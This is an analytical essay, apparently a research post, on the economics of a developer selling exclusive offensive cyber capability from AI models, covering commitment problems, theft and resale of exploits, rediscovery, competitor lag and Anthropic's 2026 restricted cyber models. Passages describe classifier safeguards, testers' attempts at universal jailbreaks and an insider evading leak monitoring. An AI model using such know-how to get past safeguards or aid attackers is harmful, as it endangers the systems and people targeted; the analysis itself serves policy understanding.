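Before signing a contract, the developer in the illustration prefers one buyer at $100 million a year to two at $40 million each. But once the first buyer has paid for a year, the developer could earn another $40 million by secretly selling to a second buyer, and the first buyer would bear the entire $60 million loss. The seller therefore has trouble making a promise not to sell again believable, which is called the *commitment problem*.

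The problem hurts honest sellers too. A buyer that is sure of a second sale will pay only $40 million. If it puts the chance at one in three, it will pay $80 million, which is what the developer could earn by openly selling to both buyers. So an exclusive sale is worth attempting only if the buyer thinks the chance of a secret second sale is below one in three.

*Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994) analyses this problem for a supplier whose customers compete with one another. The supplier would gain from committing publicly to all its contracts at the start, but this would require contracts that cover every eventuality. Without them, each customer fears that the supplier will later give a competitor a better deal at that customer's expense.

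After one buyer has agreed to a deal, a supplier can be tempted to sell more to that buyer's rival. *Opportunism in Vertical Contracting* (Do and Miklós-Thal 2020) uses a market with two shops in which the price is 1 minus the total quantity on sale. If supply costs nothing, total profit is highest when each shop sells 0.25 at a price of 0.5, which brings each one 0.125. Once shop A has agreed to this, the supplier and shop B can jointly gain by raising B's quantity to 0.375. B's revenue rises to 0.141, while A's falls to 0.094, so A loses twice as much as the other two gain. If the supplier makes its offers in secret, both shops expect this and pay less from the start, and the supplier's profit is 11% lower than if it could commit.

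McAfee and Schwartz show that a promise to treat all customers alike generally fails to protect them, even when they are identical. It would also fail to protect an AI developer's first customer, because the right to match a second customer's terms wouldn't restore the value that the second sale destroyed.

McAfee and Schwartz suggest that exclusive contracts may be so common because sellers need to reassure customers. A promise to supply nobody else is crude but easy to check, because a single other customer proves that the seller broke it. If the seller instead promised to supply others only in ways that don't harm the first buyer, the two could easily disagree about whether a sale was harmful.

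### What contracts, audits and repeated dealing can do

A contract can set a penalty for selling the capability to a second buyer, but the penalty has to allow for the chance that nobody finds out. In the illustration, a second sale is worth $40 million a year to the developer. If the first buyer has a 20% chance of discovering it, the penalty must exceed $200 million, twice the annual price, to deter the sale. A spy agency may also be unwilling to enforce the contract in court, where it would have to describe what it bought.

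Staged payments let the first buyer enforce exclusivity without going to court. Suppose it pays $8.3 million a month but would cut this to $3.3 million if it discovered a second customer, who also pays $3.3 million a month throughout. Compared with keeping its promise, the developer gains $3.3 million for each month it hides the second sale and loses about $1.7 million for each month after the first buyer finds out. Over two years, the developer profits from cheating only if the first buyer takes more than eight months to notice. If the first buyer would cancel altogether, the developer has to hide the sale for more than 14 months to profit.

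Exclusivity therefore depends on how quickly a buyer can detect a second sale. With a finished exploit, this is almost impossible, because copying it leaves no trace with the original holder. Hosted access to a model is easier to check. An auditor could compare the developer's customer list, billing records and use of computing power, and check that every request came from the one approved customer. The auditor would still have to rule out a second copy of the weights running somewhere else. The customer might not welcome an audit, because the request logs would show what it had been attacking.

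Repeated dealing gives the seller a reason not to favor one customer at another's expense, even without an audit, and Do and Miklós-Thal work out how strong that reason is. In their model, a supplier renegotiates with each of its two customers at random times. If it offers one a better deal that harms the other, it ignores that harm only until it next negotiates with the harmed customer, who will then pay less. The supplier is therefore less opportunistic if it cares more about future income, renegotiates more often overall, or renegotiates more often with one customer than with the other. If it renegotiates equally often with both, some opportunism remains however patient it is.

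Do and Miklós-Thal find that exclusivity is hard to keep because the seller can't commit to the terms of future contracts, so lengthening the current contract doesn't solve the problem. A customer who can renegotiate every month can punish a second sale within weeks. But this threat deters the seller only if the customer would learn of the second sale and the seller expects to have something left to sell. A developer about to lose its technical lead has much less future income at stake.

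### Theft and resale

A seller that keeps its promise of exclusivity can still lose control of what it sells. The best-documented example is Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for intelligence agencies. Trenchant sold only to the United States and its close allies. But the head of the company, Peter Williams, a former employee of Australia's signals intelligence agency, stole eight of Trenchant's tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker that supplies the Russian government.

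Zero Day, a security news site that has followed the case through the court documents, reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Williams first wrote to the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell one tool for $240,000. The largest contract, in December 2023, was for $2 million. The last, in June 2025, was for $500,000, with $300,000 due at once and the rest in two later payments.

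Operation Zero protected itself much as Hacking Team had. It paid an initial sum after checking that a tool worked, and further sums if the tool kept working. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that in one deal Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. So a thief can offer support for what he sells, provided he still has access to the people or code needed for updates.

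The eight contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, and Williams received about $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The loss to Trenchant is harder to establish. The Justice Department's plea announcement, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, put it at more than $35 million, but that figure matches the estimate Williams gave the FBI for the worth of just two of the eight tools. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. The judge ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million Williams had already agreed to pay, as Zero Day later reported.

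The theft cost Trenchant far more than the $4 million Williams was promised. The restitution is nearly three times that amount, and the $35 million estimate is nearly nine times. A thief doesn't bear the owner's loss, so he can profit from selling at a price the owner would never accept. A good salary didn't prevent the theft either, as Trenchant paid Williams more than $775,000 in 2024 alone.

Trenchant took a long time to discover the leak. In October 2024, two and a half years after Williams first approached the broker, the FBI warned the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant kept that code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had unrestricted access and copied it to a portable drive. He also oversaw the company's internal investigation, which ended with the dismissal of one of his subordinates, and he continued selling code. He removed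 anything that identified him or the company before sending the code, so hidden marks meant to trace a leak might not have survived.

The tools also spread beyond the first buyer. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero, but he still sold the Russians at least one more tool. American officials say that Operation Zero resold stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

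In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. On the same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the Treasury also sanctioned five associated people and companies, including another exploit broker and a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. The sanctions freeze any property they have under American jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The State Department used a law against the theft of trade secrets for the first time. These measures could not restore exclusivity to the agencies that had relied on the tools.

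Trenchant may also have built at least part of Coruna, the set of iPhone exploits that reached suspected Russian spies and then criminals. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that it did, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Prosecutors have never said what the eight stolen tools did, so it is unclear whether Williams had anything to do with Coruna.

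Coruna shows how an analyst can tell copying from independent discovery. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that all three users had the same underlying framework, with the same unusual way of disguising its code. Separate teams might find the same flaw, but they would be unlikely to write the same program around it. The timing also matters. Google first captured part of the kit in February 2025, 13 months after Apple had patched the browser flaw it used. Old exploits may leak more readily because their owners have less reason to guard them, in which case a late leak harms the exclusive buyer much less than an early one.

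A model's weights would be a bigger loss than any of these tools. Williams needed three years and eight separate sales, whereas a single copy of the weights would transfer the whole capability. The file is very large, so an unusual transfer should be easier to spot, but an insider who oversees the monitoring could evade it. An exclusive contract should specify whether the buyer may reduce its payments after a theft, because otherwise the buyer bears the whole loss from the seller's poor security.

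### When someone else finds the same flaw

The usual figures for rediscovery still come from two 2017 studies, and they differ. Ablon, in a study for the research organisation RAND, found a rate of 5.7% after a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found an overall rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones.

Much of the gap comes from which flaws each study counted. Ablon studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep secret. Herr and colleagues took reported flaws in widely used software and looked for those that more than one party had found. The reported flaws probably include more that are easy to find, and bug bounties attract many people to the same code.

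The two rates also cover different periods. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so 12.7% isn't an annual rate and isn't directly comparable to Ablon's annual rate of 5.7%.

Herr and colleagues also had to correct their own numbers. In their July 2017 version, the overall rate reached 19.6% in 2016, and they suggested that rediscovery might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The October revision gave the lower figures, but its conclusions were much the same.

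Neither study measures quite what an exclusive buyer needs to know. Lawfare pointed out about the RAND data that a flaw becoming public is different from a rival agency finding it and keeping quiet. Public disclosure usually leads to a patch, whereas a silent rediscovery leaves the exploit working but ends the buyer's advantage over that rival.

At the RAND rate, rediscovery was a minor risk. If the capability in the illustration were a single exploit that public disclosure made worthless, a 5.7% annual chance of disclosure would reduce the two-year price from $200 million to about $189 million. A hypothetical 20% monthly chance would reduce it to about $41 million.

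AI tools are pushing the risk towards the second figure for some software. Linux kernel maintainers already see several researchers report the same AI-found bug on the same day. d'Antoine's "half-day" argument is a reason to expect more of this. Many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on skills that used to stay within separate teams. These models get the most practice on the most popular software, which is also what attackers most want to break into. d'Antoine therefore describes a flaw in that software as already "halfway to n", or halfway to being publicly known, before anyone finds it.

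D'Antoine warns that the same exploit may also turn up in a rival customer's collection even when the supplier has kept its word. This makes rediscovery a more believable excuse for a second sale, which also worsens the commitment problem. A buyer could ask the seller to deposit a dated copy of the exploit with a third party, then compare it with any version that surfaces later. Matching code would point to a leak or a resale, and different code would fit rediscovery.

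D'Antoine gives no measured rate, and flaws that are found sooner may not be fixed sooner. She describes defenders facing decades of neglected problems, with no clear way yet to automate patches fast enough to keep up with automated discovery. Many newly reported flaws may also never lead to a usable exploit. The controlled tests with AI models showed much less overlap on difficult bugs than the kernel maintainers see, so exploits for obscure or hard targets may still last for years. The RAND and Harvard figures describe human researchers, so an analyst who applies them to a popular browser or phone today will probably overstate how long exclusivity lasts.

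A patch rarely shows how the vendor learned of the flaw. Apple didn't credit any outside researcher when it fixed the browser flaw that Coruna used. Someone who had paid for exclusive use of an exploit for that flaw would have seen only that it stopped working on updated phones.

### When another developer catches up

A buyer of model access cares less about losing a single flaw than about losing its lead. The relevant *lag* is the time between one developer's model reaching a capability and the rival buyer getting an equal model elsewhere. The rival could get one from another leading company or a developer in its own country, or download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has made the weights public.

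These sources can lag the leader by quite different amounts. In the test on six bugs linked to Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in some of its attempts, while the open-weight Kimi K2 never did. An exclusive contract for a model like Mythos would have protected its buyer less against a rival that could buy from OpenAI than against one that depended on Kimi K2. The test is small, and an attacker with time to spare may need only one success in several attempts.

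Lags on particular tasks can also close very fast. Public models could not find the Chrome flaw in Xint's test, but two months later they could find it cheaply. Two months is much too short to use as a general estimate, but the example shows why an analyst should measure the lag on tasks the buyer cares about. A model can match the leader at finding simple bugs while remaining well behind at building complete exploit chains.

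Public release dates can overstate or understate a developer's lead. A competitor may have an equal model for months before releasing it, and could supply a government privately during that time. A model that equals the leader on a published test may still need much more expert help to produce a working attack. A fair comparison would give teams of similar skill the same budget and targets, and record when each model first breaches a target.

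Competitors can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training their own model on a large number of the leading model's answers. A developer that supplies a single customer exposes its model to much less of this copying than one that sells to the public, so exclusivity can help preserve the lead that makes it valuable. The protection is incomplete, because the customer could train a model on the answers unless the contract and monitoring prevent it. The developer may also sell a closely related model for ordinary work, from which others can learn some of the same skills. Skilled employees can also take methods to a competitor without copying any answers.

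If the rival in the illustration gets an equal model after seven months, from a developer that won't supply the first buyer, the first buyer's right is worth $8.3 million a month for seven months and $3.3 million a month for the remaining 17. Its two-year value falls from $200 million to about $115 million.

The developer could also sell to the rival from the start. The first buyer would then pay $80 million for two years of shared use, and the rival would pay about $23 million for the seven months before it could get the capability elsewhere. The total of about $103 million is about $12 million less than the $115 million from an exclusive sale. If nobody catches up, the difference is $40 million.

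| Months until the rival gets an equal model | Exclusive sale | Sale to both buyers | Exclusive sale if the first buyer can also get the new model free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $95m | $90m | $25m |
| 7 | $115m | $103m | $58m |
| 12 | $140m | $120m | $100m |
| 24 | $200m | $160m | $200m |

The extra revenue from exclusivity equals V × (1 − 2d) × the lead in years, where V is what a sole buyer would pay for a year. A longer lead increases this gain, but there is no gain if d is above one half.

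The last column covers a new model that anyone can download. The first buyer then has no reason to pay the developer after the lead ends, so a seven-month lead is worth only $58 million. An open-weight model that catches up therefore reduces the developer's revenue more than a foreign model that only the rival can use.

Resale and theft matter less when the developer's lead is short. Suppose each has a 1% chance per month of giving the rival the capability. If no other developer catches up, these risks lower the two-year price from $200 million to about $176 million. If another developer will catch up after seven months, they lower it only from $115 million to about $113 million, because there is less exclusivity to lose. An analyst with limited time should usually start by estimating how soon another developer will catch up.

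### Why a short lead makes the seller hurry

A seven-month lead lowers the price of exclusivity compared with a longer lead, and it also means that any delay takes a larger share of that price. Suppose the first buyer will be able to download an equal model seven months from now, and a sale today brings in $58 million. If the developer spends three months checking the buyer, talking to its government or hesitating, only four months of the lead remain and the price drops to $33 million. With a two-year lead, the same wait would also cost $25 million, but that would be an eighth of the price instead of more than two fifths.

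Developers rarely know when a competitor will catch up, which adds to the pressure to sell quickly. If a competitor has a one-in-seven chance of catching up each month, it has a 37% chance of doing so within three months, and a developer that waited that long might have no lead left to sell. Two developers that reach the same capability at about the same time each have a reason to approach the most eager buyer before the other does.

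D'Antoine sees the same effect in the exploit trade. Suppliers of half-days have to find and deliver them quickly, and customers have to decide quickly whether to accept the risk. Customers usually can't inspect an exploit before they buy it, and the longer they wait, the more likely it is to lose its value.

Haste can undermine exclusivity. A rushed sale leaves the developer less time to find out whether a customer protects what it buys or passes it on, and the buyer less time to arrange audits and staged payments. A buyer that knows the developer's lead is short can also bargain harder, although it loses useful months by holding out.

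Pressure to sell soon can discourage an exclusive deal, because exclusive contracts take longer to agree than ordinary access. The two sides have to define what the developer may not sell, to whom and for how long. In the earlier case where only the rival gets the new model after seven months, the exclusive price starts at $115 million and falls by $5 million for each month of negotiation, while selling to both buyers today would bring in $103 million. If the exclusive deal takes more than about ten weeks longer to negotiate, the developer earns more by selling to both. With a two-year lead, it could spend eight months on the negotiations before selling to both became more profitable.

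## Comparing an exclusive sale with the developer's ordinary business

In the illustration with invented numbers, a two-year exclusive right brings in $115 million if the buyer's rival gets an equal model after seven months. The sale could drive away ordinary customers, so its appeal depends on how much the developer earns from its other business.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company filed accounts with US regulators before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, which was 47% more than in the second quarter and about 12 times as much as in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic takes in $184 million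 a day and would take in $115 million in about 15 hours.

OpenAI hasn't gone public, and its recent revenue figures come from unnamed sources who disagree. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. But in late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion.

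The two reports may use different measures. Annualised revenue usually stretches a short period's income over a whole year. OpenAI's version adds a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). For a leading developer today, $50 billion a year is a reasonable, fairly cautious round figure for revenue.

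### What exploit and spyware firms earn

The public figures for the exploit and spyware trade are much smaller. These come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

| Seller or buyer | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | All revenue from 70 government clients, 2003–2015 | $44m |
| NSO Group | 31 contracts with Mexican agencies, 2011–2018 | $61m |
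| NSO Group | Installing Pegasus for Saudi Arabia, 2017 | $55m |
| US National Security Agency | Budget for secretly buying software flaws, 2013 | $25m |
| Specialist exploit firms | One customer's yearly subscription to about 25 zero-days, 2011–2013 | $2.5m |

The Saudi figure comes from anonymous sources, while the Mexican government disclosed its own spending. Hacking Team's revenue averaged less than $4 million a year. NSO Group's was roughly $250 million in a good year, but in the third quarter Anthropic took in that much in less than a day and a half.

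Nobody publishes a figure for the total value of the trade. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries, including investors and other connected parties as well as vendors. A rough guess for worldwide spending on zero-days is a couple of billion dollars a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would add 4% if it captured $2 billion, the whole of that spending.

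### Why a large developer has little to gain

These figures suggest that a very large developer selling exploits would risk its main business for a small addition to its income. Cutting prices would attract some extra buyers, but probably not enough to make the added income large. Criminal groups can't pay tens of billions of dollars, and a state that could would struggle to hide the payments. The developer also gains more from working with other technology companies than from helping people attack them.

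In the illustration, $115 million is 0.23% of a developer's $50 billion annual revenue. Losing the customers who bring in that share for a year would offset the entire sale. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year, so losing 12 of them for a year would be enough.

Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the developer no longer has to serve the customers who leave. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%. If 15% of the lost revenue would have been profit, the developer would have to lose about 1.5% of its revenue for a year to offset the gain from the sale. The true threshold is probably lower, because a developer that has committed to buying computing power years ahead must keep paying for it when customers leave.

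Whether the $115 million sale pays also depends on the chance of exposure. The table counts lost revenue in full and shows the highest chance of exposure at which the sale still pays.

| Revenue lost for a year if the sale becomes public | Developer earning $50bn | Developer earning $200m |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | Pays even if exposure is certain |
| 5% | 4.6% | Pays even if exposure is certain |
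| 20% | 1.2% | Pays even if exposure is certain |
| 100% | 0.23% | 58% |

For the larger developer, the argument holds unless it is very confident of secrecy or expects customers not to care. The smaller developer could lose more than half of its revenue for a year and still make a net gain.

The risk of exposure makes any sale less attractive relative to no sale, but it can also strengthen the case for an exclusive sale over a shared one. In the illustration, the exclusive sale brings in $115 million and selling to both buyers brings in $103 million. Suppose each buyer has an independent 10% chance of exposing the deal, and exposure costs the developer $500 million. The exclusive sale is then worth $65 million on average and the shared sale only $8 million, because adding a second buyer raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 19%.

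### How much a damaged reputation might cost

There is no public case of a large AI developer selling exploits to an attacker, so analysts must estimate the loss to the developer's ordinary business from looser comparisons. One is Anthropic's dispute with the US government, which began when the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

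Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Companies list possible harms in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't measure actual harm. Some customers may also have admired Anthropic's refusal, whereas a developer caught selling exploits could expect much less sympathy.

OpenAI's recent trouble suggests that customers can quickly take their money elsewhere. The reported $50 billion was about 20% below the company's internal target, which implies a shortfall of around $12.5 billion a year. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. But those customers were reacting to the product they use, and they might care much less about a contract that doesn't affect them, especially if the developer still has the best model.

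An exclusive sale would directly affect some of the developer's customers and suppliers. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, the first companies to receive Mythos were large firms that build or maintain critical software. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud. If Anthropic sold an exploit for Google's Chrome or Android, it would be helping to attack a company that supplies much of its computing power. A dispute with one such supplier could cost more than a boycott by many small customers.

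A government can also interrupt a developer's whole business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. They show how a government could respond to a secret exploit sale, though they had nothing to do with one. A developer earning $50 billion a year would lose $137 million if it had to take all its products offline for one day, which is more than the exclusive sale brings in.

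### Which developers are most tempted

A developer with $200 million in yearly revenue has much more reason to consider the sale, since $115 million is 58% of that. With a 15% profit margin, it would lose only $30 million of profit if every customer left for a year. The main doubt is whether such a small company would have anything worth $115 million, since the price depends on the length of the developer's lead and training a leading model costs far more than this company's yearly revenue. A buyer might also worry that a small developer couldn't protect the model's weights.

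Financial trouble increases the temptation to sell, but only if the sale is large enough to help. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Landymore, and a $115 million sale would cover about 19 hours of that loss. The same deal could save a small company that needs $100 million to survive. If that company expects to close anyway, it also has little reputation left to protect, and its creditors and the people attacked would bear much of the harm if the deal went wrong.

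A firm that specializes in offensive capabilities has no bank or hospital customers to alienate, and its costs are mostly legal. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that WhatsApp sued NSO Group and won an order barring the firm from targeting its users, but the judge cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million. The remaining damages are less than 2% of what NSO earned in a good year. The order could cost NSO much more, because its customers pay for access to messages on apps like WhatsApp.

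Specialist firms don't train the leading models, but they could adapt an open-weight model. A large developer might also try to protect its reputation by selling through a specialist partner. That would add another company that could leak the arrangement, and customers who found out might not see much difference between this and a direct sale.

A state-backed developer may not need to make a profit. Its government can replace lost revenue, and domestic customers may have few alternatives. Comparing an exclusive sale with ordinary revenue then does little to predict what the developer will do, although the comparison still matters if the state wants the company to win business abroad.

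Ownership rules can discourage an exclusive sale. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust with no financial stake in the company that can elect a majority of the board. These rules make it easier for directors to turn down a profitable sale, but the duty to balance interests doesn't forbid one.

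An employee might gain from a sale even when the company as a whole would lose. Peter Williams made $1.3 million by selling exploits he stole from his employer, which lost many times as much. A large developer's ordinary revenue does not deter an insider like him.

### Whether the sale could stay secret

Some sales stay secret for years. In 2016 the FBI paid the exploit firm Azimuth Security $900,000 to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The seller's name didn't become public until 2021, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. Known cases like this can't show how often secrecy fails, because the record excludes sales that are still secret.

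A sale is easier to hide when it is small relative to the developer's revenue. The $115 million would be hard to notice in two years of revenue totalling $100 billion. At the developer earning $200 million a year, the buyer would account for more than a fifth of all income, and investors would probably ask who it was. The companies with the most to gain relative to their size would therefore find the money hardest to conceal. Even the largest developer would struggle to explain a payment of several billion dollars.

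Employees may also object. OpenAI reportedly dropped the "countries plan" to profit from rivalry between governments because employees talked of resigning. A developer can avoid such opposition at first by telling only a few people about a sale, but it then depends on each of them staying quiet for longer than the two years in which the money arrives. A manager who expects to leave soon may care less than the shareholders would about the risk of a later leak.

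### When a capability is worth far more than today's exploits

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on the size of the current trade, because past spending on single exploits is poor evidence of what a state would pay for lasting access to most of a rival's computer systems.

The price would still have to be very high to tempt a leading developer. If the sale were certain to be exposed, and exposure cost the developer 5% of its $50 billion annual business for one year, it would need at least $2.5 billion from the sale to break even. That is about ten times NSO's revenue in a good year and a hundred times the National Security Agency's 2013 budget for buying software flaws.

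Governments do make security deals of that size. In 2017 India agreed to buy a package of Israeli weapons and intelligence equipment, including the spyware Pegasus, for about $2 billion. Pegasus's share of the price isn't public and may have been small. But the deal suggests that a state could pay for an offensive capability as part of a much larger arrangement, perhaps one that includes diplomatic support. An analyst who looked only at exploit prices would miss this.

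More exploits alone probably wouldn't justify such a price, because buyers have limited staff to use them and prices fall as supply grows. The capability would have to offer something buyers couldn't get by purchasing more of what is already on sale, and that rivals couldn't soon copy. Few buyers could afford it, and most would be states, so the reaction of the developer's other customers would depend heavily on which state bought it. Many might accept a defence contract with the developer's own government but leave over a sale to a hostile one.

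### One model with many uses

An exploit has hardly any ordinary commercial use, so selling it exclusively does not directly cost the seller other revenue. But a developer that withholds a whole AI model from the public to protect one buyer's exclusive access gives up the model's revenue from coding, research and office work.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a new model would add 10% to a developer's yearly revenue. The developer earning $50 billion would gain $5 billion a year, so withholding the model for more than about eight days would cost it more than the $115 million sale brings in. The developer earning $200 million would gain only $40 million over two years, so it would earn $75 million more by reserving the whole model for one buyer.

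Competition makes withholding a new model more expensive. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. A developer that kept its newest model off the market would have to compete using older ones, and might need to offer larger discounts to keep its customers.

Withholding a model can benefit its developer. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected defenders, Fortune (2026) described this as unusual for a company preparing to sell shares, but said it could pay off in the long run. Customers may trust a developer more after it gives up revenue for safety. They would have no reason to if the developer had withheld the model to give one attacker an advantage.

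If the developer can separate the dangerous capability, it could sell the full model to one buyer and offer everyone else a version with safeguards against writing exploits. It would then keep its ordinary revenue, so the exclusive sale would only have to cover its own costs and the risk of exposure.

Those costs could still be high. If outsiders can get past the safeguards, the exclusive buyer has paid for something its rivals can use too. Making the safeguards stricter to reassure that buyer will also block some legitimate security work and ordinary programming. For the developer earning $50 billion, losing 0.23% of its business for a year to stricter safeguards would cancel out the gain from the sale. An analyst should count only the business lost to the extra strictness, since a responsible developer would need some safeguards anyway.

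### Using the capability instead of selling it

A developer can also earn money from an offensive capability without selling it to an attacker, most obviously by finding and fixing flaws for paying customers. OpenAI describes the cybersecurity products in its Daybreak programme as a major focus, according to Forlini, though it hasn't published their revenue. An exclusive contract with an attacker would restrict this work, so the comparison should include the lost security revenue and any loss of customers.

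A developer could gain more from using its best model for its own research than from selling it. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, according to Nolan. Rijo reports that Anthropic also said it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A developer with a clear lead could keep its best model for this work and sell weaker ones at a high price, which would also protect the best model from distillation.

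In the illustration, suppose internal research use lets the developer release a model one month earlier, and that model adds 10% to yearly revenue. The developer earning $50 billion a year gains about $417 million, more than three times what the exclusive sale brings in. The developer earning $200 million gains less than $2 million. Internal research is therefore a much better alternative to an offensive sale for a large developer than for a small one.

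The two options don't always conflict. A developer could use the model to improve its own software while one buyer used it for attacks, as long as the contract allowed this and there was enough computing power for both. They conflict more when computing power is scarce, because work for the buyer then delays the developer's own research.

A developer could also use the capability to attack others itself, for example by stealing a competitor's research or trading on companies' private information. It wouldn't have to share the gains with a buyer or trust one to keep quiet. But it would commit the crime directly, and its targets could include its own customers and suppliers. A large developer would risk the same ordinary revenue as in a secret sale and have less chance of blaming somebody else.

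## Judging the restricted cyber models of 2026

A large developer has little to gain from secretly selling a dangerous capability to one attacker, but it can still earn money from the capability by choosing who may use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026. An analyst can judge whether either programme amounted to an exclusive sale by asking whether the developer promised any customer that it would refuse others, whether the price reflected scarcity, how long the restriction lasted, and whether the customers wanted to attack systems or repair them.

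### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

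Participants were to use the model for defence and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of up to about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 participants. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

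In the hypothetical example, a sole buyer pays the developer $100 million a year. When Glasswing began, Anthropic instead gave its customers up to $100 million in free usage credits, although these cost Anthropic only the computing power that customers used.

Quartz (2026) reports that a small number of users reached the model without authorisation on the day it was announced. Anthropic said its investigation found that the breach was contained within an outside vendor's systems. A customer that had paid to be the only user would have lost its exclusivity that day, even though the developer had kept its promise.

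On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

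### From a restricted model to restricted uses

A week later, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing participants. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called *classifiers* screen each request. If a request concerns hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the safeguards on hacking.

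Fable 5 is therefore a degraded version of Mythos 5, but it is just as good for most work. The classifiers determine how well this protects the full version. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks when nobody tried to get around the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method of defeating the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short first test.

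Apart from a suspension under a US export order, this division between generally sold and restricted models has lasted. In September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then the dangerous capability was no longer confined to one restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a cyber skills test, while the general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, scored 76.3%.

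Since 6 October, Anthropic has used a single application scheme for security work on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels.

| Level | Who can apply | What it adds | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | None by default |
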